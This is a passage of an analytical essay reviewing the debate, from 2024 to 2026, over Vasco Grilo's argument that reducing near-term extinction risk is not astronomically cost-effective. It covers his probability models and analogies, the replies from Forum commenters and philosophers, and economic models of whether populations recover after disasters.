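Thorstad was more doubtful about other existential risks. If they are high, another catastrophe will probably follow, as in his earlier model, and if they are low, it will be hard to find a catastrophe to prevent. Many of the supposed dangers also come from large, well-funded industries that donors struggle to influence. He gave the example of OpenAI, where effective altruists put in $30 million or more, hoping to make AI development safer, but lost their place on the board after a dispute in late 2023. These are reasons to expect a small reduction in risk, or a short future after it. They don't show that when the risk of extinction falls, the probability moves mainly to worlds that end a little later. Thorstad also didn't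 think rapid diminution was enough on its own. He wrote that some actions do have a real chance of lasting effects, so he added a second argument, that the possible good and bad effects largely cancel out.

Grilo also cited with approval Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a public calculator that by default counts no effects of existential risk work after the year 3023. The cut-off gives him little support. Rethink Priorities chose it because the distant future is so uncertain, and users can move it as far out as they like. By default, a project affects the level of risk for only a few decades, but in some simulations humanity then survives to colonise the galaxy. With a longer horizon, existential risk work has a higher expected value than the other causes under the parameters Rethink Priorities found plausible. The estimates are so unstable that 150,000 simulations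 aren't enough to determine whether the average is positive or negative, and it takes billions to do so. That may be a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it isn't evidence that the effects of existential risk work end.

### The exponential model

Grilo gave one formula for the fading. Let v be the value of the future in lives, and suppose the difference between the two density curves shrinks exponentially as v grows. To find how much a world of value v adds to the expected value, multiply v by the change in its probability density. The result is proportional to

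v × e^-v

At his expected value of 1.40 × 10^52 lives, this is about 10^(-6.08 × 10^51), a decimal point followed by some 6 × 10^51 zeros. Multiplying it by v still gives a number that is practically zero, so the astronomically valuable worlds add practically nothing to the result.

They drop out because of the unit used for value. An exponent has to be a pure number, so the full expression is e^(-v/s), where s is the amount of value over which the added probability falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Grilo wrote e^-v with v in lives, which sets s at one life. A world with eight billion lives then gets a factor of about 10^(-3.5 billion), which is also effectively zero. The mean value of the added probability is one life, so on this model, rescuing everyone now alive from certain extinction would be worth about one life.

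Grilo surely didn't believe that, and he offered the formula as an illustration. A more sensible scale changes the result completely. If s is eight billion lives, the mean gain is eight billion lives, and at Grilo's price for reducing risk, saving a life costs about $580, the same as when counting only people alive today. If s is 10^50 lives, the gain is astronomical again. In the comments he defended the formula by saying that exponential decay "is quite typical in many contexts". That may be so, but the result depends on s, and he doesn't say in the post how large s should be.

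### How much depends on the tail

Exponential decay is also unusually fast. If the moved probability instead follows a power law, with a density proportional to v^-2 between 1 and 10^54 lives, each tenfold increase in value makes it ten times less likely that the future is worth at least that much. Every tenfold range then contributes about 2.3 lives to the mean, and there are 54 such ranges, so the mean is about 124 lives and Grilo's conclusion holds easily.

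With v^-1.5, a tenfold increase in a future's value makes it only about 3.2 times less likely. The mean becomes 10^27 lives, the square root of the upper limit. Most of the probability still goes to nearly worthless worlds, as Grilo expected, and half goes to futures with fewer than four lives, but the rest is enough to make the project astronomically cost-effective.

| Density of the moved probability | Lowest value (lives) | Mean gain (lives) | Lives saved per dollar |
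|---|---|---|---|
| e^-v | 0 | 1 | 2.2 × 10^-13 |
| v^-2 | 1 | 124 | 2.7 × 10^-11 |
| v^-2 | 8 billion | 8.1 × 10^11 | 0.18 |
| v^-1.5 | 1 | 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^14 |
| v^-1 (loguniform) | 1 | 8.0 × 10^51 | 1.7 × 10^39 |

GiveWell's charities save a life for $5,000, or 0.0002 lives per dollar. If the lowest value is one life, work to reduce extinction risk is as cost-effective when the exponent is about −1.85. Changing the exponent from −2 to −1.5 changes the mean by a factor of nearly 10^25, and no one knows how to measure the exponent.

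The third row starts the curve at eight billion lives, assuming that averting extinction usually saves at least the people now alive. The benefit is no longer astronomical, but saving a life costs under $6, which makes the work about 900 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. So even if Grilo is right that the benefit fades fast, extinction work can be an excellent use of money, given his figure for the cost of reducing risk.

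Someone unsure which row is right has to weight each one by its probability rather than pick the one that looks most natural. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the original multiplication is correct contributes 3 × 10^27 lives per dollar by itself. That contribution would fall below what GiveWell's charities achieve only if the chance were less than about 7 × 10^-44. Grilo had made the same kind of argument against Thorstad in 2023, when he said that even a tiny credence in the time of perils was enough.

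### Life expectancy, a pen and moving mass

Grilo also offered three analogies. The first compares humanity's future with a human life. A year of survival for eight billion people, each living a hundred years, is worth 8 × 10^7 lives, or 5.71 × 10^-45 of the expected future. The same fraction of a hundred-year life is 1.80 × 10^-35 seconds. We could infer practically nothing about someone's life expectancy from a lower risk of death over so short a period, so Grilo thought that we can infer practically nothing about the value of the future from a lower risk of extinction in the near term.

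Cotton-Barratt replied that preventing a death adds a lot to life expectancy, however short the dangerous period is, unless the person would die moments later anyway. He asked why Grilo's argument didn't also imply that medical care at birth has a negligible effect. Birth is about 0.0001% of a life, yet lower infant mortality has been one of the main causes of longer life expectancy. He thought humanity might be in a similarly dangerous early period.

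Grilo answered that the numbers are too different. Birth is about a millionth of a life, while the next year directly affects about 10^-43 of the future's value, and he thought it astronomically harder to influence the whole through so small a part. More generally, he held that a risk is harder to reduce when more is at stake. Cotton-Barratt accepted this as a rough starting expectation, but argued that changing only the value at stake shouldn't change the difficulty. Deflecting an asteroid, for instance, takes the same rocket whether 10^16 or 10^52 lives would follow. He allowed that donors may already have taken the cheapest chances to protect something valuable, but doubted that they had done so thoroughly for extinction risk. He said Grilo was keeping his starting expectation despite a striking reason to revise it.

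Larks, another Forum user, objected that almost nothing can happen in 10^-35 seconds. A bullet travelling at 250 metres per second takes about a thousandth of a second to pass through a person, and protecting an otherwise healthy person for that long could give them another fifty years of life, about a trillion times as long as the protection lasted. Larks thought that transformative AI was a similar threat, which humanity would have to stop only once.

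Grilo replied that a person about to be shot has a life expectancy of a thousandth of a second, so a fair comparison would need protection over a far shorter time than that. If humanity is in the same position, he added, the expected value of its future isn't astronomical. But the person's life expectancy is that short only if the bullet is almost certain to hit. If there is a 10% chance that it hits, and the person would otherwise live another fifty years, their life expectancy is 45 years before anyone intervenes, and stopping the bullet adds five. Their expected future is long, even though a large part of it depends on one millisecond. The chance of dying in any period depends on what can happen in it, and a year is long enough for a nuclear war. Grilo's remaining defence is that near-term risk is tiny or that another danger will follow soon, but both are empirical claims, which an analogy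 can't establish.

The second analogy is about a pen that disappears from Grilo's desk while he is away for ten minutes. At the speed of light it could be 180 million kilometres away, but it is probably in his home, very unlikely to be outside Portugal, and even less likely to be on Mars. Grilo argued that the probability taken from extinction should likewise mostly end up close to where it started.

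People search the house first for a lost pen because they know how pens move, but distance in value doesn't work the same way. A world that an asteroid destroys in 2049 and one that lasts a billion years can be identical until the asteroid hits or misses. A world where humanity survives 2049 but dies out in 2050 requires a second disaster, so in that respect it may be further from the destroyed world than the billion-year world is.

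The third analogy has the same weakness. The farther someone has to move a heavy object, the less mass they can move with a given effort, and Grilo expected probability mass to behave the same way. But "mass" here is only a name for an amount of probability. The effort needed to shift it depends on the causes someone has to change, and that effort need not grow with the value of the result.

### Permanence and bias

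Grilo also rejected the argument that, even if all this is true of extinction, reducing existential risk must permanently raise the value of the future because an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. He called this begging the question, and said supporters need evidence that projects with permanent effects exist and that these are the ones groups such as 80,000 Hours recommend. He thought Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which presents a framework for assessing "lasting alterations" to humanity's future, also took the existence of such alterations for granted.

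Grilo is right that a definition can't show that a grant will work. If a donor pays for research on pandemics, the label "existential" doesn't show that the research lowers any risk. But the argument for preventing extinction depends on whether the grant reduces the chance of extinction and whether humanity has a good chance of lasting once that danger is past, not on the definition.

He also suggested why so many people, including his earlier self, had found the calculation convincing, and compared the calculation with supposedly logical arguments for the existence of God. One explanation was deference to authority, with Bostrom's calculation as the example. Another was "binary bias", in which people imagine that the future will be either worthless or astronomically valuable, and that a project that prevents the first outcome must deliver the second. A third was scope neglect, the tendency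 to respond too little to the size of a number. Grilo thought people notice that the future could be enormous, but not that the change in its probability could be correspondingly tiny. He added that people had always guessed the link between near-term risk and the value of the future, without data or detailed models.

The charge of binary bias is partly fair, since the simplest versions of the calculation have only two outcomes. But Grilo's own distribution includes many futures, and it still gives 3.04 × 10^39 lives per dollar as long as the probability spreads over them in proportion. Cotton-Barratt agreed that people make these kinds of mistakes, but said that pointing them out did not justify Grilo's assumption that the far-future benefits practically vanish. The complaint about guessing also applies to Grilo's formula, because he had no data on how fast the added probability declines.

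## Replies and later developments, June 2024 to 2026

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Grilo's post within two hours. He asked about medical care at birth and described an imaginary risk for which the standard multiplication clearly works.

### A 1% risk to everything

Suppose someone added a 1% risk that the universe ends immediately and changed nothing else. If an empty universe has no value, this would lower the expected value of the future by 1%. On Grilo's estimate of 1.40 × 10^52 expected lives, removing the risk would restore 1.40 × 10^50 expected lives.

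Cotton-Barratt saw three ways to accept this and still deny that preventing near-term extinction has astronomical value:

- the near-term risk of extinction is itself astronomically small;
- real extinction risks differ from the imaginary one in some important way;
- the future does not have astronomical expected value.

He found the third fairly plausible, but noted that Grilo wasn't using it. Grilo said he "sort of" took the second. He agreed that removing the risk would do astronomical good, but thought it practically impossible. In his view, the cost of eliminating a risk tends to infinity as its duration shrinks to zero, and a danger to the whole universe is astronomically harder to remove than one to humans alone. He didn't take the first way out. In this exchange he guessed a 10^-7 chance of extinction over the next decade, which is far too high to cancel 10^52 lives.

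Grilo supported the point about duration by observing that any task gets harder with less time. But how long a danger lasts is different from how long people have to prepare for it. For example, people might have decades to prepare for an asteroid strike that lasts seconds.

His answer also moves the dispute to the cost of reducing risk. If risks that are both brief and vast are nearly impossible to reduce, the standard calculation gets that cost wrong. Grilo had taken it from his own table, at $460 million per basis point. With 1.40 × 10^52 lives at stake, a basis point would have to cost about $7 × 10^51 for extinction work to do only as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. Nobody in the discussion explained why it would cost that much.

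### Surviving one year at a time

In September 2024 a Forum user called tobycrisford put the objection as a formula. Let p be the chance of extinction in the next year and U the expected value of everything after that year if humanity survives it. The expected value of the later future is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × U = (1 − p)U

If a project lowers p by an amount dp, the expected value rises by U × dp. When U is astronomical and dp is not astronomically small, the gain is astronomical. This calculation doesn't require guessing how near-term risk relates to the value of the future.

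The formula assumes that U stays the same when p falls, and Grilo rejected that assumption. He asked readers to imagine 101 possible futures, numbered 0 to 100, with future i worth 10^i − 1. Future 0 is extinction in 2025 and is worth nothing, future 1 is worth 9, and future 100 is worth about 10^100. The gain from a project is the change in each future's probability multiplied by that future's value, then summed. The result depends on where the probability goes. Here are the gains from eliminating a 1% chance of future 0:

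| Where the 1% goes | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|
| All to future 1 | 0.09 |
| Equally to futures 1 to 100 | 1.1 × 10^96 |
| All to future 100 | 10^98 |

Grilo expected something close to the first row, even if the other 99% of the probability was already on future 100. It is strange for him to accept this case, because everyone who survives 2025 without the project's help reaches the best possible future, while the people it rescues get a future that had no chance of happening before.

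To reach the far future, humanity has to survive every year until then, so the chance of getting there is the product of the yearly survival chances. A project that raises the first factor raises the product unless some later factor falls. The user asked whether Grilo meant that preventing extinction in 2025 makes extinction in 2026 or later more likely, even if humanity survives until then, by just enough to leave the chance of reaching the far future unchanged. Grilo answered, "Yes, I think so." He added that he didn't expect people to get worse at preventing disasters, but thought it far easier to move probability from extinction in 2025 to extinction in 2026 than to an astronomically valuable world.

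For example, if the extinction risk is 1% in each of two years, the chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. If a project removes the first year's risk and the second year's stays at 1%, the chance rises to 99%. The chance would stay at 98.01% only if the second year's risk rose to 1.99%.

The second year's risk could reach 1.99% without that year becoming more dangerous for every world. Without the project, 100 of every 10,000 possible worlds would die in the first year and 99 in the second. If the project rescues all 100 but they die a year later, the second year's deaths rise to 199, or 1.99%. Grilo's assumption therefore amounts to saying that rescued worlds die a year later anyway. This could happen if, for example, a project delayed a dangerous weapon by a year and changed nothing else. But if half the rescued worlds faced only the ordinary 1% risk in the second year, half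 the benefit would remain, which would still be astronomical. At Grilo's price for risk reduction, extinction work falls to the level of GiveWell's charities only if about one rescued world in 10^43 goes on to an ordinary future.

tobycrisford sympathised with the idea that effects fade, but thought Grilo had applied it to the wrong quantities. What a project today should leave almost unchanged, on this view, is the risk of extinction in some distant year *if humanity reaches that year*, and how good that year is *if humanity reaches it*. Holding those two fixed leads straight back to U × dp.

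### Near misses and worse futures

Dan Keys, another commenter, asked readers to imagine many civilisations about as advanced as ours. Some end up with astronomical value, and some of those had near misses, when slightly worse luck would have killed everyone. There must then be others that did have worse luck and died out, but would otherwise have done just as well. He argued that unless such cases are vanishingly rare, saving a random civilisation from extinction has astronomical expected value, and that we don't know enough to rule out that humanity is one of these civilisations.

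Grilo replied that civilisations which come close to disaster and still reach a great future are vanishingly rare. That is hard to maintain, because his own distribution gives a probability of about 3% to futures of between 10^53 and 10^54 lives. He would have to hold that great futures are fairly common but that hardly any civilisation which reaches one came close to disaster. Linchuan Zhang questioned an earlier step in the argument, asking why anyone should believe that some civilisations achieve astronomical value. Grilo answered that this mattered less than how quickly the added probability declines.

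Fin Moorhouse, who posts as finm, suggested drawing possible futures as a line of percentiles, from the worst outcome someone considers possible to the best, and shading the area that preventing extinction adds. In the usual story, outcomes cluster at ruin and near-best futures, and preventing extinction moves people from the first cluster to the second. His example was a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island who must risk a week on a raft to reach port. If they survive the week, they will probably live for decades.

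In Grilo's picture, the probability taken from extinction would go only to a narrow range of futures with value near zero. Moorhouse added two other possibilities. The measures that prevent extinction might also rule out the best futures, as if the castaway could be sure of rescue by waiting two months for a ship, but would suffer lasting damage to their health. Or the probability might spread to futures worse than extinction as well as better ones, and then "you'd need to explain why this is a good thing to do". Both possibilities deserve more attention than Grilo gave them, because neither requires worlds saved from extinction to die soon afterwards. If the futures after survival are bad as often and as severely as they are good, U is zero and so is the gain. Grilo answered that he expected the probability of both astronomically good and astronomically bad worlds to rise only infinitesimally.

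Ariel Simnegar argued that human extinction would still cause a loss even if another intelligent species with good values replaced humans. That species would probably take millions of years to evolve, and in that time the expansion of the universe would carry many galaxies out of reach. By one estimate, about a five-billionth of the reachable universe is lost each year, so a ten-million-year delay would mean losing 0.2% of it. Grilo replied that he had no strong view about successors and that his main claim didn't depend on them.

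### Whether measured effects set the prior

When critics asked why worlds saved from extinction should do so badly, Grilo usually appealed to his prior, that no project he knew of had an estimated effect on welfare beyond a few centuries.

Cotton-Barratt gave conservation as an example. Extinction is permanent, or at least lasts for millions of years, so early efforts to save a species may preserve it indefinitely. Grilo replied that he had meant effects on wellbeing, and that he wanted actual evidence instead of hypothetical examples. Cotton-Barratt thought people were bad at measuring long-term effects, so he preferred to work out how an effect would come about, using data where available. He described Grilo's method as assuming that the rest of the distribution looks like the part that can be measured, and Grilo accepted this description. Cotton-Barratt thought this method was more likely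 to produce large errors on a question so far beyond the data.

His argument is stronger here. Nobody has followed a health programme for three hundred years, so we would have no measurements of effects that far out whether or not they existed.

Grilo also tried treating health programmes and extinction risk reduction alike. The chance that a health programme still has a given effect after many years can also be written as a product. A larger effect in the first year raises that chance, but the effect may still shrink to practically nothing. tobycrisford accepted this for health programmes, because if the chance of a large effect in the distant future is tiny to begin with, raising the first factor cannot make it big. But for extinction, both of them had assumed that the chance of a vast future was already substantial.

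Grilo also asked, on Ord's posts, whether Ord planned to validate empirically his framework for lasting changes to humanity's future. Ord said that most projects don't have permanent effects and aren't meant to. But although someone else would probably have made the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's discoveries later, Ord doubted that their effect would reach zero until people had discovered practically everything that followed from them.

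The argument with tobycrisford had begun that summer, under a post by Ord (2024), *On the value of advancing progress*. Grilo claimed there too that effects fade within a few centuries, and tobycrisford brought up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Grilo estimated that a war with at least one nuclear detonation would kill 9.68 million people on average, and doubted that preventing this would improve the distant future much. He pointed out that the Black Death killed about half of Europe, and asked whether the world would be meaningfully worse for it a thousand years later.

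The other side then replaced the war with an engineered pathogen that would probably kill everyone. They argued that releasing it would surely matter in five hundred years unless no conceivable action had more than a tiny chance of causing extinction, or humanity had practically no expected future by then anyway. Grilo chose the first option, in the sense that any action's effect on immediate extinction risk is astronomically low for its cost. This is again a claim about cost, and it differs from the argument in his June post, where a project can reduce the risk at an affordable price but the benefit doesn't reach the far future.

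### Agreement for another reason

tobycrisford agreed with the title of Grilo's post and thought that reducing near-term extinction risk was probably not astronomically cost-effective, because U is not astronomical in the first place. As in Thorstad's simple model, U can be that large only if the risk is already tiny or humanity is in a time of perils, which tobycrisford compared to playing Russian roulette now and stopping soon.

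On this view, the multiplication is sound but one of its inputs is wrong. This is easier to defend than Grilo's position because it doesn't require rescued worlds to be doomed. But Grilo's 2023 reply to Thorstad, that even a tiny chance of a time of perils makes U enormous, applies to it.

Grilo didn't adopt that view. He closed the discussion on 4 September 2024 by saying he still guessed that the future is astronomically valuable and that no interventions are astronomically cost-effective.

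### Chappell and the weight of unlikely models

Grilo was still defending his scepticism in late 2025. In November he discussed it in a conversation that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) shared in *Debating Vasco Grilo About Soil Nematodes*. In December he argued about it with the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), who had written in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a single credible model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, even if it deserves only 1% credence.

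In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objected that people need evidence to assign such probabilities. The time of perils hypothesis requires that risk is very high now, drops by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or a billion years. He saw no obvious reason to put the chance of all this near 1%, or even near 10^-15. For comparison, he described a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and said he would readily give it a probability below 10^-100.

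A commenter, David Mathers, thought the comparison unfair because people generally want humanity to survive and will work towards it, while hardly anyone wants the carols. Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell had argued that critics must show the hypothesis's probability is negligible, not just low, and he had not tried to settle what that probability is.

Grilo added an example in which ten billion people face a 10% risk of extinction over the next ten years and practically none ever after. He wrote that removing the risk could still be worth almost nothing, because if it only postponed extinction by a second, it would add just 317 years of human life. But the example contradicts itself, because if humanity dies one second after the ten years end, the risk after ten years wasn't practically zero. The example is the two-year case with a much shorter second period.

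Chappell replied that some ways of averting extinction delay it by only a second while others delay it far longer, and that the longer delays account for the high expected value. He also thought Grilo was relying on a single model, rapid diminution, and should have averaged over every model he found credible.

Grilo agreed that he should average, but said that people choose the weights carelessly. He imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2, 20 or 200. If 60% chose 2 and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average would be 45.2, which is absurd. Giving each wrong answer a modest-looking weight of 3.3% would still produce an average of 9.19.

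The gravity example is a good reason not to assign 1% by default. But we know the children's average is wrong because physicists have measured gravity, and nobody has comparable evidence that a long future after a near miss should get a weight of 10^-43. Grilo added that for any distribution with a finite mean, value multiplied by probability density must eventually fall to zero, but this doesn't determine where the fall begins. In his own loguniform distribution, the product is constant up to 10^54 lives.

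Chappell said this was roughly how he treats Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a stranger promises a fantastic reward in return for a small payment. But he found the stakes of existential risk much more credible than the stranger's promise, and did not continue the discussion.

### Growth and "value extinction"

In July 2026 Grilo posted a short derivation that looks much like the formula he had resisted. He defined "value extinction risk", r, as the probability that the expected value of the future drops to zero during some period. Otherwise the future is worth (1 + g)V, where V is its expected value without growth in the period and g is the growth in value. The expected value is then

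V(1 + g)(1 − r)

A small cut in r raises this by V(1 + g) times the cut, whatever happens after the period. The increase equals tobycrisford's U × dp, where U = V(1 + g) and dp is the cut.

Grilo did not say that he had changed his mind, and the two positions can be reconciled. His June 2024 argument was about human extinction, which a project might only postpone. Value extinction is by definition the loss of the whole future's expected value, and his equation keeps V fixed when r falls, which amounts to assuming that averting the loss preserves all of that value. He and his critics had been disputing whether any real project lowers r in this sense. However, he blurred the distinction by using his guess for the risk of human extinction, again about 10^-7 over ten years, as the value of r.

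He was mainly interested in comparing safety with growth. Raising growth (g) by a small amount is worth (1 − r)/(1 + g) times as much as cutting extinction risk (r) by the same amount. If population stands in for value and grows by the expected 7.83% from 2026 to 2036, the ratio is about 0.93. An extra 10^-7 of growth, or about 830 more people in 2036, would therefore be worth nearly as much as removing the whole extinction risk for the decade.

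That holds only if the extra 830 people make the entire future proportionally larger, and in 2024 Grilo thought that effects like this fade. He did not favour either in practice. He wrote that he had little idea what drives the value of the future, and that he would prioritise reducing that uncertainty over both.

### Do populations recover?

*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) examines the idea that extinction is far worse than any disaster with survivors. It uses economists' models of whether a change in today's population lasts. The paper appeared as a book chapter in August 2025, and Grilo posted a summary a year later. Alexandrie and Eden accept that future lives count equally and that the future is probably vast. They question the beliefs that humanity eventually recovers from anything short of extinction and that saving lives is the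 cheapest way to increase the number of people in the long run.

They compare risks by a long-term value ratio:

share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

If policymakers care only about people alive now, they will spread their money until an extra dollar prevents the same expected loss of present lives on every risk. A donor who cares about every generation then does the most good by working on the risk with the highest ratio of the share of long-run lives lost to the share of present lives lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. A disaster that kills half of humanity but reduces the total number of lives ever lived by only 1% has a ratio of 0.02. If the population instead stays forever at half of what it would have been, the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

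| Model | What determines family size | Ratio for a disaster that kills people only |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Beliefs about the ideal family | 1 |
| Malthusian | Natural resources per person | Below 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Parents' wealth and the cost of their time | Below or above 1 |

If norms alone determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population never makes up the loss. In the Malthusian model, fewer people share the same land, so they grow richer and have more children until the population returns to its earlier size. Only this model, of the three, clearly supports recovery. But in it, a permanent increase in natural resources also raises the population permanently, so saving lives need not be the best way to increase the population.

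In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, a disaster affects fertility in both directions. Wages rise because workers are scarce, so parents can afford more children, but the time they spend raising them costs more in lost pay. In the chapter's calibration, a loss of more than about 13% of the population leads to a proportionally larger loss in the long run. The ratio of long-run loss to initial loss peaks at just under 2.4, for an initial loss of about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden take this only as a sign that such cases could exist.

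Their more general result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and wrecks half the factories and farms, each survivor has as much to work with as before. Wages and decisions about having children therefore don't change. The population stays at half the size it would have been without the war, and the ratio is 1.

Saving lives now could also add many future lives. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and adding one person's share of the world's capital costs about $40,000, so $100 pays for 0.0022 of a life with its share of capital. If that permanently raises the population in proportion, and 10^24 people are still to come, it adds 2.75 × 10^11 future lives. This is over 1,000 times the 200 million that Greaves and MacAskill gave for health spending to reduce extinction risk. Alexandrie and Eden warn readers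 not to take the number literally, since the model would have to hold indefinitely.

This suggests that other work may be worth as much as preventing extinction, but it doesn't make preventing extinction less valuable. Grilo had nearly the opposite reason for doubting that extinction work is special. He argued that no project's effects last, whereas in these models even quite ordinary projects have lasting effects.

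The ratio depends on policymakers having already balanced their spending across risks. If they spend too little on preventing extinction, even counting only present lives, an extra dollar spent on it does more good than the ratio implies. Grilo added that donors can't buy protection against a disaster of one particular size. Money for pandemic preparedness makes mild epidemics, terrible ones and extinction all less likely, so each project's actual ratio is an average across disasters of different sizes. He thought this narrows the differences between projects but doesn't show which ranks first.
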